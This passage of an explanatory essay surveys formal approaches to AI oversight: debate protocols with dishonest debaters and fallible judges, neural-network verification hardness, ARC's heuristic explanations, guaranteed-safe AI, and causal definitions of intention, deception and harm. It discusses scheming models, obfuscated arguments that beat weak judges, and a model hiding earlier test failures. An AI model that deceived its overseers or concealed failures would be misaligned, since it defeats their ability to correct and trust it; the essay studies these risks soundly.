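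The Lean theorem gives a probability of 3/5 for both completeness and soundness. The soundness figure agrees with the paper's 2/5, because the Lean figure is the probability that the honest side wins, whereas the paper's is the probability that a false claim succeeds. Irving has said that the Lean probabilities only need to be above 1/2.

The proof also counts how many oracle questions each player asks. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the project's page in Lean's package index, Reservoir, the proof doesn't cover memory use and counts only oracle questions as time. It therefore doesn't establish the full running times in the table.

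The coin toss in the Lean version also differs from the paper's. In the paper, each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and drop any whole part. The result is fair if either number is. The Lean version takes its random numbers from outside the debate, so the proof does not cover this safeguard against a rigged coin.

Formalizing the theorem seems to have changed little of substance. The Lean proof has different constants, which the paper advises readers to trust over its own. According to Reservoir, the Lean version is also slightly stronger, because it requires the conclusion to be insensitive only to departures from the actual oracle, not from every possible oracle. But the paper's printed definition already has this form.

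Lean's kernel guarantees that the theorem follows from its definitions, but the oracle in those definitions is an idealised person who answers each question independently with a fixed probability, however persuasive the debaters have been. Only experiments can show whether human raters come close to behaving this way.

### Betting on where the flaw is

Writing out a whole argument can be a heavy burden. An AI programmer, for example, would have to justify every line of a large change to a program in advance. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to the original idea of unpacking only part of the argument, and change Bob's job so that he no longer has to find the flaw. Each round goes as follows:

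1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into q smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each of them is true.
3. Alice picks one of these claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. The next round is about that claim.

In every round but the last, the protocol compares the probability Bob gives a claim with the probability implied by those he gives its parts. In the last round, human judgement settles the claim.

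Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 0.9 and Alice says this is too high. She gains 0.9 if the claim turns out false and loses 0.1 if it turns out true. If 0.9 is correct, her average gain is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0. She can therefore gain on average only by knowing where Bob is wrong and in which direction.

This removes most of the benefit of obfuscation. If one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which, Bob gives each a probability of 0.9. Alice will usually pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she again hides the flaw among ten smaller claims, his estimate will usually be off by only 0.01.

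The same doubts can defeat some honest arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest argument to be stable. For chosen numbers ε and ρ, changing the probabilities of the smaller claims by less than ε must change the probability of the conclusion by less than ρε. The main theorem takes ρ = 1/2, so if ε = 0.1, the conclusion's probability must change by less than 0.05. An argument that needs all ten of its claims to be true fails this test, because reducing each claim's probability from 1 to 0.9 reduces the conclusion's to 0.35. An argument that needs only a majority of eleven claims to be true passes, because the same reduction leaves the conclusion's probability above 0.999.

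The theorem concerns average rewards. Let n be the length of the question:

- **Completeness:** if Alice can answer every smaller question and her argument is stable, an honest Alice earns at least (1 − ε)/n against any Bob, on nearly all questions.
- **Soundness:** for any Alice there is a Bob of limited size who keeps her average reward to at most P/n + η, where P is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more.

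Alice therefore earns less if she is often wrong than if she is honest. If honest, stable arguments exist for nearly all questions and Bob always responds almost as well as he can, Alice's best strategies give the right answer with probability above 1 − 4ε. Soundness doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument may make an honest Alice lose but doesn't help a dishonest one.

Bob's effort is comparable to Alice's, as the abstract describes it, only in the sense that it grows moderately with n for a fixed ε. The bound on his size contains a factor of 2 to the power 2q, where q, the number of claims per round, is about c(8/ε)ᶜ for arguments of length nᶜ. With ε = 0.1 and c = 2, leaving aside unspecified constants, q is about 12,800 and the factor has over 7,700 digits, even though this ε guarantees only 60 per cent accuracy. A much smaller Bob may be enough, but the theorem doesn't show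 it. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but training would still have to find him, because the proof constructs him by a procedure that needs the true answers, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge nobody could run in practice.

One way to make an argument stable is to back each judgement with many pieces of evidence and take a vote. This requires the pieces to be independent, which the protocol cannot check. If the pieces share a hidden error, the argument can be stable but wrong, and the safety guarantee no longer applies.

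Brown-Cohen and colleagues apparently used Lean while working on the proof, since they credit it in their acknowledgements with exposing gaps in Irving's understanding of earlier versions.

### Whether the debaters learn to be right

The theorems about debate compare strategies or describe the outcome of ideal training, but they don't establish whether actual training reaches that outcome. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who must learn the judge's standards. In each round, a Proposer answers a new question, a Responder argues back, and both see the judge's verdict. The debaters never see the correct answer, and they know only that the judge belongs to a given set of possible judges.

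Lechner and colleagues first consider the case where the two debaters cooperate to find the truth. For each set of judges, they define the debate learning dimension as the number of wrong answers that the worst sequence of questions and verdicts can force, across all the ways a game could unfold. They prove that this number is the lowest limit on mistakes that any strategy without randomness can guarantee. If the dimension is infinite, no such strategy can guarantee a finite limit.

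Some opponents can lead to much worse results. In one example, every round asks the same yes-or-no question, and the Proposer chooses between two arguments. The first makes the judge answer correctly whatever the Responder says, and the second makes the judge adopt the Responder's answer. The Proposer starts with a random answer and a random argument and changes them only after losing. One time in four, it starts with the wrong answer and the second argument. If the Responder then always repeats the Proposer's answer, the Proposer wins every round and is wrong every time. Against a Responder that always names the opposite answer, the Proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

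Ordinary training would probably get rid of a Responder who always agrees, but such a Responder counts as optimal here. Even the best Responder loses every round to a perfect Proposer, so no strategy does better in the worst case. Lechner and colleagues fix this by counting only the losses a Responder could have avoided. But they also construct a case where debaters who meet the improved standard can be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They suggest exploring cooperative training. Their examples prove that opposition between debaters can fail, but don't show that it usually does.

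The example with the agreeable Responder is also relevant to the 2025 paper's advice that developers can use Alice's average reward to tell whether training has worked. A high reward is reassuring only if Bob is a good opponent. Otherwise, Alice may be winning because Bob doesn't contradict her.

Adversarial training has some experimental support. Lechner and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, which found that training language models to win debates against copies of themselves made the judge more accurate. This suggests that such training can help, but it doesn't show that the debaters got close to an equilibrium.

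### Judges who make mistakes

Every protocol relies on the judge to answer some small question correctly. In the formula with three variables, suppose the judge misreads the entry for x = 1, y = 0 and z = 1 as false. Bob can then win by always choosing y = 0, so one error among eight entries makes Alice lose even though the formula is true. If the judge misread the entry for x = 0, y = 1 and z = 1 instead, Alice would still win by starting with x = 1. The judge's average accuracy therefore doesn't determine who wins, because a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards questions that the judge gets wrong.

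The 2023 theorem allows for random disagreement among raters but not for systematic errors, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the oracle is wrong about some set of questions. Lechner and colleagues study a related question, how wrong verdicts affect debaters who are still learning. For every d, they construct a set of judges of dimension d where k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to k × d, even when the debaters cooperate. They also give a strategy that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average for any set of judges of dimension d. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels cause far fewer mistakes, about k plus a term that grows more slowly. In one of their examples, cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average if the judge is always right. If a third of the verdicts are wrong, the debaters can be wrong half the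 time, which is no better than guessing.

Language models can stand in for the weak judge in experiments. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had stronger models debate coding and logic problems before weaker models from the same family. In one pairing, Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged, and in another, Gemini 3.1 Pro debated and Gemini 3 Flash judged. Debate outperformed the baselines when the judge was above a certain level of ability. This supports the premise that a weaker judge can benefit from debate, but suggests that the judge can't be arbitrarily weak.

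A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge?* pointed out that models from the same family may understand each other unusually well but also share blind spots. Shared blind spots would be the more serious problem for oversight, because an honest debater might miss the same error as the judge. Elasky and colleagues thought shared blind spots were the more likely effect and planned to test pairings of models from different families.

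## What can be proved about one trained network

The theorems about debate rely on assumptions about how debaters and judges behave. A theorem about a single trained network needs no such assumptions, because the network is a fixed mathematical function once training is over. If X is a defined set of inputs and B is a defined set of bad outputs, then "for every input in X, the output is not in B" is a formal statement. B could be the set of strings on a given list, but it could not be the set of all deceptive answers, because deception has no agreed definition.

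Computers round their results, so the value of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions, as Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) point out in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*. A theorem about the network that people actually run therefore has to specify that order, though the main obstacle is finding a proof.

### Splitting a network into cases

Many networks consist largely of ReLU units. A ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise, so relu(x) = max(0, x). Here is a network with two of them:

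f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2

Suppose that any output above 1.5 is bad. A quick way to look for a proof is to find the range of each unit separately and combine the two. The first unit lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so f lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These interval bounds are correct, but they don't exclude 1.5. They are loose because the method ignores the fact that both units receive the same x. Splitting the inputs at x = 1 solves the problem:

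- If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit is off and f(x) = x.
- If x is between 1 and 2, both units are on and f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1.

The true range is 0 to 1, so the network never gives a bad output.

The same method works for larger networks. Once we fix which units are on, the network is linear, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) shows that standard linear programming can then answer the question. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, and for 50 units 2ⁿ is more than 10¹⁵. All of them occur when a network has n inputs between −1 and 1, each feeding its own ReLU.

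A good verifier skips most of these combinations. In the example, the first unit is never off, so one split is enough. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a general-purpose solver may try every combination, whereas the Reluplex algorithm delays each split as long as possible. This lets Reluplex handle larger networks, but its worst-case running time is still exponential.

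### Why no method is fast for every network

*Reluplex* (2017) also includes a proof that the problem is NP-complete. The proof turns any 3-SAT problem into a network, with one input per variable. The condition "a or b or c" becomes

1 − relu(1 − a − b − c),

which is 1 if at least one variable is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds up these values, and the total equals the number of conditions exactly when the inputs solve the problem. Further units keep the inputs at 0 or 1, since otherwise setting every variable to ½ would satisfy every condition. A verifier that was fast for all ReLU networks could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which most complexity theorists believe is impossible.

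Even small networks can be hard to verify. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves hardness for networks with only two layers. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, prove it for networks with many layers but only four units per layer and a single number as input. They encode an assignment of true and false values to variables as that number in base 4, using the digit 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false, true" becomes 0.131, or 29/64. The gap between the digits matters because a network computes a continuous function. In ordinary binary, numbers just below ½ start with a 0 and ½ itself starts with a 1, so no continuous function can reliably read the first digit. Verification is easy with one unit per layer, and it remains open whether it is hard with two or three.

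| Network | Difficulty of finding out whether any input gives a certain output |
|---|---|
| No ReLUs, only linear units | Fast |
| ReLU, one unit per layer | Fast |
| ReLU, four units per layer | NP-complete |
| Transformer with fixed-precision numbers, inputs of any length | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Idealised transformer encoder, inputs of any length | Undecidable |

EXPSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with exponential memory. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve the problem in the fourth row in less than doubly exponential time. This is because a fairly small transformer can count up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, where N grows with its size, so the shortest input it accepts may be about that long. For N = 6, that is 18 billion billion symbols. No real product accepts an input that long. Limits on length or precision make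 the last problem in the table decidable, but it can still be very hard. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* shows that some cases with fixed-width arithmetic are at least as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked in exponential time.

As with tests for corrigibility, these results concern methods that must work in every case, and a particular trained network may be much easier to verify than one that encodes a 3-SAT problem. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a network can represent some functions that the usual training method can't learn efficiently, yet training succeeds on most practical tasks. Verification might also be easier in practice than in the worst case, but nobody has shown that it is.

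One bad input is enough to prove that a network is unsafe, and anyone can check it by running the network. But the hardness results also imply that some safe networks have no short proof of safety that a computer could check quickly, unless NP equals coNP (the class of problems where a "no" answer is quick to check). Lean's kernel checks proofs quickly relative to their length, but that doesn't help if the shortest proof is too long to write down.

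### The argument that no certificate is possible

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, turns these results into a trilemma. No way of verifying alignment over an open-ended range of inputs can have all three of these properties:

- **Soundness:** it never certifies a misaligned system.
- **Completeness:** it certifies every aligned system.
- **Tractability:** its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system.

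For ReLU networks, this follows from NP-hardness if P ≠ NP. Agarwal also argues from undecidability, but acknowledges that this argument doesn't strictly apply to deployed language models, which have fixed context windows and finite precision.

Another argument in the paper is meant to hold even if P equals NP. A fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, so an aligned and a misaligned system could give the same outputs on all of them. This is true of a verifier that only runs the system, but Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, and a verifier that can read the weights has more information than the outputs. In the paper's own example, a system with one weight θ outputs 1 whenever its input exceeds θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A verifier can read θ and compare it with 0.05, which is sound, complete and fast.

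What remains of the trilemma is less discouraging than the paper's title, because completeness is the property developers can most easily give up. A sound verifier that sometimes returns "I don't know" still never certifies a bad system. Developers need a certificate only for the network they want to deploy, so if the verifier can't certify one network, they can train another. Agarwal accepts that sound and fast verifiers exist for limited ranges of inputs. In practice, they can't yet certify anything as capable as a modern language model. Ladner and Althoff (2026) report in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers do not yet scale even to the full versions of the small open language models they studied.

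### Does the theorem have to be as long as the weights?

Some theorems about language models hold for every network of a given design. For example, the proof that an ordinary language model can produce any banned string includes none of the model's weights. An older objection, that any theorem about GPT-3 would take up at least 175 gigabytes because the model has 175 billion weights, is therefore false as a general rule.

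Less obvious examples come from machine-checked results on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens it draws information from. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) examines how many heads a network with a single attention layer needs to compute a yes-or-no function of n bits. If the function depends only on how many bits are 1, the number of heads needed is exactly the number of times the answer changes as that count rises from 0 to n. With five bits, computing whether most are 1 takes one head, because the answer changes only between two and three. Computing whether the count is odd takes five heads, because the answer changes at every step.

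The lower bound holds because each head contributes one linear function of the bits divided by another, and the divisor is always positive. Multiplying the total by all the divisors leaves its sign unchanged and gives a polynomial whose degree is at most the number of heads. A polynomial of degree four can't change sign five times. So a network of this kind with four heads, however it is trained, will give the wrong answer about whether the count is odd for at least one of the 32 possible inputs.

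GPT-5.6 Sol derived the main theorems in about nine and a half hours, and Lean has checked all the results. Viswanathan and colleagues put considerable effort into defining the problem and then reviewed the theorems, work that Lean can't do. The results concern one attention layer with a simple readout, so they are far from a theorem about a deployed model. They also show only what a network can or can't represent. The function a given network has learned depends on its weights.

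The old objection is partly right about theorems of that kind, because the statement has to identify the network and the proof will normally have to use its weights. But a computer can read 175 gigabytes of weights, so people don't have to. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) divides such a proof into two parts. The first is a general argument, short enough for people to read, that a certain program returns a correct bound for any weights. The second is a record of running that program on the actual weights. The more serious problem is that this record can be far longer than the weights.

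### Using an explanation to shorten the proof

Gross and colleagues measured how much an understanding of a network can shorten the record. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with about 8,300 weights, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that each network's attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, so the largest dominates. The head then copies whatever it attends to.

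The proofs give a lower bound on the share of all inputs that a network answers correctly. The true share averaged 99.92 per cent.

| Method of proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the network's main parts separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

Separating the parts made the proof about four million times shorter, because it needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. This lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Using more of the explanation shortened the proof again but weakened the guarantee considerably, and some cruder short proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003 per cent. Even the two-million-step proof takes about 250 operations per weight.

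The guarantees weaken because the explanation doesn't account for small numbers in the weights that look like noise. If a hundred such errors of size 1 have random signs, they typically add up to about 10, but a proof that can't rule out that they all have the same sign has to allow for 100. In a deeper network, these worst cases compound from layer to layer, which Gross and colleagues identify as the main obstacle to extending the proofs to larger models.

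The method is also a strict test of explanations, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes, because an inaccurate explanation leads to a weak guarantee. Researchers usually judge explanations of language models more loosely. They often train a second, more readable network to imitate one layer of the model, then check which of the second network's labelled features are active. In an example from Ladner and Althoff, a prompt about culturing a pathogen activated pathogen features, but after a small change of wording, the dominant features concerned workplace culture.

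Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to bound how far a readable network can differ from the layer it imitates, across a range of paraphrases. For one layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, retraining the readable network with this bound in mind reduced the bound by about 90 per cent. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to survive a paraphrase. This is partly because GPT-2 itself changes its prediction for the next word in 21 per cent of cases when a single word is replaced with a synonym. The guarantees also cover each layer separately and assume that the inputs from earlier layers fall within a certain set, which nobody has proved.

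Such guarantees can be combined, but errors can grow. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) certifies simplified replacements for individual blocks of language models with up to three billion weights, and proves in Lean how the errors combine. If each replacement is off by at most ε and each later block at most doubles a difference, the total error after 12 blocks is guaranteed to be at most 4,095ε. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies more modest statements about attention, such as which tokens receive the most, for all inputs close to a given one.

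### What a run of clean tests shows

Testing avoids all these difficulties and works for networks of any size. As with the banned strings, a run of tests without a failure puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of 3,000 independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This drops to 5 per cent when p is about 0.001, so the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is about 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 failures in a million uses.

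After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so showing that failures are rarer than one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure. Nobody needs that much assurance about a minor fault, but a model that handles billions of requests could cause a catastrophe by failing on one of them.

Even a small mismatch between the tests and real use weakens the limit considerably. Suppose 1 per cent of real requests are of a kind that the tests never included. The model might fail on all of them, so the limit rises from 1,000 failures in a million to about 11,000. If users change their habits, or somebody searches for prompts that cause failures, the limit no longer applies. A proof that covers every input in X avoids this weakness because it holds however people choose among those inputs, but it guarantees nothing about inputs outside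 X.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, is looking for something between a test and a proof. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the aim with a catastrophe that requires three things to go wrong at once. If each has a probability of one in a million and they are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this directly by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ trials. Someone who understood the structure could measure the three probabilities separately, with about three million trials in total.

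The saving depends on the three faults being independent. If the same rare phrase triggers all three, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate that assumes independence. Independence usually can't be proved, because it is hard to prove that something has no hidden structure. Mathematicians can't even prove that the digits of π occur equally often. Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* therefore proposes assuming by default that there is no structure, and revising the estimate whenever someone points some out. This gives a heuristic argument, which doesn't guarantee its conclusion as a proof does.

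This approach needs every surprising regularity in a network to have an explanation. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns that assumption into a formal conjecture about reversible circuits, which never send two inputs to the same output. A circuit on 3n bits counts as surprising if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10 there are about a million such inputs, and each has roughly a one in 1,024 chance of giving such an output. About 1,024 of them should therefore do so, and the chance that none does is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit that flips every bit is surprising in this sense, for the obvious reason that it turns the final n zeros into ones.

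The conjecture is that some fast checking program can recognise such reasons. For every surprising circuit, some short piece of advice would make the program accept, while for 99 per cent of random circuits no advice would. If the figure were 100 per cent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which few complexity theorists believe. The 99 per cent version is meant to keep the evidence short while giving up certainty. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, a weak form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones.

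Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture. ARC thinks that even if it is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could ever rule out a circuit that is surprising purely by chance. Even a proof would not show that anyone could find the explanations. For a large network, they might be as big as the network and no easier for people to read.

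Most progress so far has been on networks with random weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an algorithm that uses such a network's weights to estimate its average output more efficiently than sampling does. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve such algorithms. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about earlier experiments on rare outputs, reports that methods that use a model's internals also outperformed naive sampling.

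Trained networks are the harder case, because training puts structure into the weights. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find and use this structure, and has spent little time on real-world data. A method for noticing when a model does well for the wrong reasons could help detect deception, but it doesn't yet exist even as a precise conjecture. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If weights could hide a mechanism in this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless, so ARC plans to watch the structure form during training.

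*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the further problem that an explanation of why a model performs well may not need to mention that the model is also scheming, since scheming doesn't improve its performance. An explanation detailed enough to cover every feature irrelevant to performance would be far too long. In a comment on the piece, someone who has since returned to ARC wrote that the answers to most such questions are much clearer in 2026, though not necessarily more comforting.

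In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's new executive director gives the organisation about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems can do the work better. The riskiest assumption is that explaining what a network has learned is not much harder than training it. The director thinks this assumption is less likely to be true than false. If the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance this will become clear within six to twelve months.

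### Proving something about the whole system instead

Another option is to prove that the network's actions will have acceptable results, without proving anything about the network itself. Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI combine three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the actions will satisfy the specification if the world model is right. A neural network may suggest the actions and even write the proof without being trusted, because the verifier checks the proof.

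Suppose a system fills a water tank 100 centimetres deep. The world model is that an open valve raises the level by at most 2 centimetres a minute, and the specification is that the tank never overflows. Each minute, the system opens the valve only if the level is 97 or lower. Under this world model, the level can never exceed 99, which proves that the system meets the specification. If the pressure in the pipe rises and the valve delivers 4 centimetres a minute, the level can reach 101 and the tank overflows. The proof is still valid, but it relied on a world model that was an empirical claim and turned out to be false.

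Defenders of the approach can reply that the claim is at least written down, so engineers can inspect it and test it separately. They can also allow for error. If the world model permits anything up to 5 centimetres a minute, the system must stop at 95, and the faster flow does no harm. A gauge can compare the model's predictions with what happens and close the valve when they disagree, which helps if they disagree before the damage occurs. This is a good answer for tanks and probably for many other machines, but it is much weaker for an assistant that talks to people, because the world model would have to predict how people react to what they read.

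In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2025) proposes avoiding much of this difficulty by not deploying the network at all. Instead, AI systems would write ordinary software and a proof that it meets a specification written by people. Tegmark calls this "vericoding". A proof checker of about 300 lines can check the proof.

At the time of the talk, in November 2025, AI systems succeeded at 82 per cent of vericoding tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. When people supplied the code and the AI only had to prove it correct, success had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. These figures are probably out of date, since AI systems have since written Lean proofs millions of lines long. Tegmark's group was also verifying the messaging app Signal.

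The method suits tasks that people can specify formally. Tegmark conjectures that as AI becomes more intelligent, a larger share of a network's knowledge can be turned into verified code. Even if he is right, people still have to specify the task. They can define what it means to sort a list or encrypt a message, but nobody has a definition of honest advice that a proof checker could use.

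## Claims that resist formal statement, and whether they always will

The lack of a usable definition is only one of four reasons why a claim about AI may escape formal treatment. Each of these claims escapes for a different reason:

- "This model is scheming." Roughly, a scheming model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Researchers have not agreed on what "pretending" or "aim" means for a neural network.
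- "This training method will make next year's models flatter their users." With a measure of flattery, the claim is precise. But it concerns a contingent fact, one that could have been otherwise, and only observation can settle it.
- "This formula captures what we mean by deception." The claim compares a formula with an informal idea, and a formal language can express only the formula.
- "A one in a million chance of catastrophe is acceptable." The probability is a number, but accepting it is a value judgement.

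The list of banned strings poses a different problem, since that claim is formal and only the proof is out of reach.

Claims like these may eventually be stated formally. Claims about scheming seem the most likely candidates, because people can come to agree on definitions. Researchers have already written formal definitions of intention, deception and harm, so we can see how well such definitions work.

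### Intention

All three definitions use causal models. A causal model is a list of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the variables that influence it. To answer a "what if?" question, one replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and recalculates the rest.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by such a question. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would have suited it just as well, had that action guaranteed the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the money is worth 100 to Bob and starting the fire costs him 10, so the fire is worth 90 and doing nothing is worth 0.

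- If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100. He would no longer want the fire, so he intended to get the money.
- If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0. He would still want the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

In general, an agent with policy π intends a set of outcomes Y if there is another policy π′ such that

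expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with Y fixed as it would be under π,

and no smaller set will do. Without the last condition, the money and the car together would pass the test, and the car would count as intended.

This definition repairs an earlier one by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. As Ward and colleagues describe it, the earlier definition counts an outcome as intended only if it is the best one possible for the agent. Their counterexample is an app that recommends videos and earns reward when people watch. It earns the most reward when a user falls asleep with the app running, although the app can't make this happen. The earlier definition implies that the app intends people to watch only in the cases where they fall asleep. The new definition applies to each situation separately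 and excludes those where the app's choice made no difference.

Nobody can read a trained model's beliefs and utilities from its weights, so Ward and colleagues add a second version that needs only behaviour. The tester fixes an outcome and sees whether the agent acts differently. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent acts optimally whenever an outcome is fixed and switches policy only when the new one is strictly better.

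Researchers tried a behavioural test of intention on GPT-4, checking whether it would act differently if the outcome were already assured. When a user reported a possible heart attack, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 had intended the user to get help. GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused once the user claimed to know already how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4. GPT-4 may have recognised the recipe only when the user named the explosive, in which case the verdict is wrong. Or it may have known all along and become more cautious when the user named it, in which case the verdict may be right. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what the model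 believed, which the behavioural test was meant to make unnecessary.

### Deception

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition of deception that builds on intention. An agent S deceives an agent T about a statement φ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false,
3. S does not believe φ.

An agent believes φ if it acts as it would after observing that φ is true, and would act differently after observing that φ is false.

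Their first example is a war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T then decides whether to attack. T wants to attack only a weak opponent, and its best policy is to attack whenever S retreats. S gets 2 if T holds back, plus 1 for the action that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. A weak S faces these payoffs:

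| What S does | What T does | S gets |
|---|---|---|
| Retreat | Attack | 1 |
| Defend | Hold back | 2 |
| Retreat, with T certain to hold back | Hold back | 3 |

A weak S therefore defends. It would have retreated if T had been certain to hold back, so it intends T to hold back. T believes that S is strong, because T acts as it would if it had seen that S was strong, and would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak. The third clause holds, oddly, because S defends whatever its type and so, by this definition, has no belief about its type, even though it can see it. The example is therefore correctly classified as deception.

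A program can apply such a definition to every situation in a small game. Sahbane and colleagues used a definition of this kind to reject deceptive policies during training, and in both their games the agent learned the best honest policy. They acknowledge that checking every situation might be infeasible in larger problems.

But the three clauses also cover cases that aren't deception. Suppose Anna gives Ben a discount to get him to buy an umbrella. Ben wrongly expects rain, and wouldn't buy the umbrella if he knew the day would be dry. Anna offers the discount whatever the weather and has no view about rain. She intentionally causes his decision, he has a false belief, and she doesn't share it, but she doesn't deceive him.

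The obvious repair is to require that S also caused the false belief. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) starts from the same three clauses and makes a similar change for algorithms, calling an algorithm deceptive if it causes someone to accept a false statement and does not operate as though the statement were true. This excludes Anna's discount if Ben expected rain anyway, but it no longer requires intention. A banking app would count as deceptive if a bug made it display yesterday's balance while it used today's to approve payments. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* recounts that philosophers criticised the traditional definition of deception for the same fault.

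Requiring S to cause the false belief intentionally would deal with both cases, but only if we also had a better test of belief. At full price, Ben would not buy the umbrella whatever the weather, so by the behavioural test he would have no belief about rain. The discount would then seem to have created that belief.

Researchers define deception differently. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) calls the concept an open question, sets intention aside, and looks at whether the system induces false beliefs that benefit it. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate information to support a belief that the model considers false. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) defines deception as an attempt to mislead with untrue information. If a model truthfully says that its last test passed to hide the nine earlier failures, the second definition counts this as deception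 because the concealment is deliberate, but the third doesn't because the information is true. Two laboratories could therefore both report that they found no deception and mean different things.

### Harm

On the simplest definition, an event harms a person if they would have been better off without it. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, discuss two well-known counterexamples. In one, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the simple definition implies that the heart attack did him no harm.

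The repair uses a definition of causation that lets us hold other facts fixed as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold that fixed and take away the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

In the other counterexample, Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but Batman has only failed to benefit him. Beckers and colleagues deal with this by adding a default, a level of well-being to compare the outcome with. An event then harms someone if

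- the outcome is worse for that person than the default, and
- the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Robin is not harmed by going without golf clubs if he had no reason to expect them, because the default is then having none. But if he were Batman's caddy and had received a new set every year, the default would be having them, and going without would harm him.

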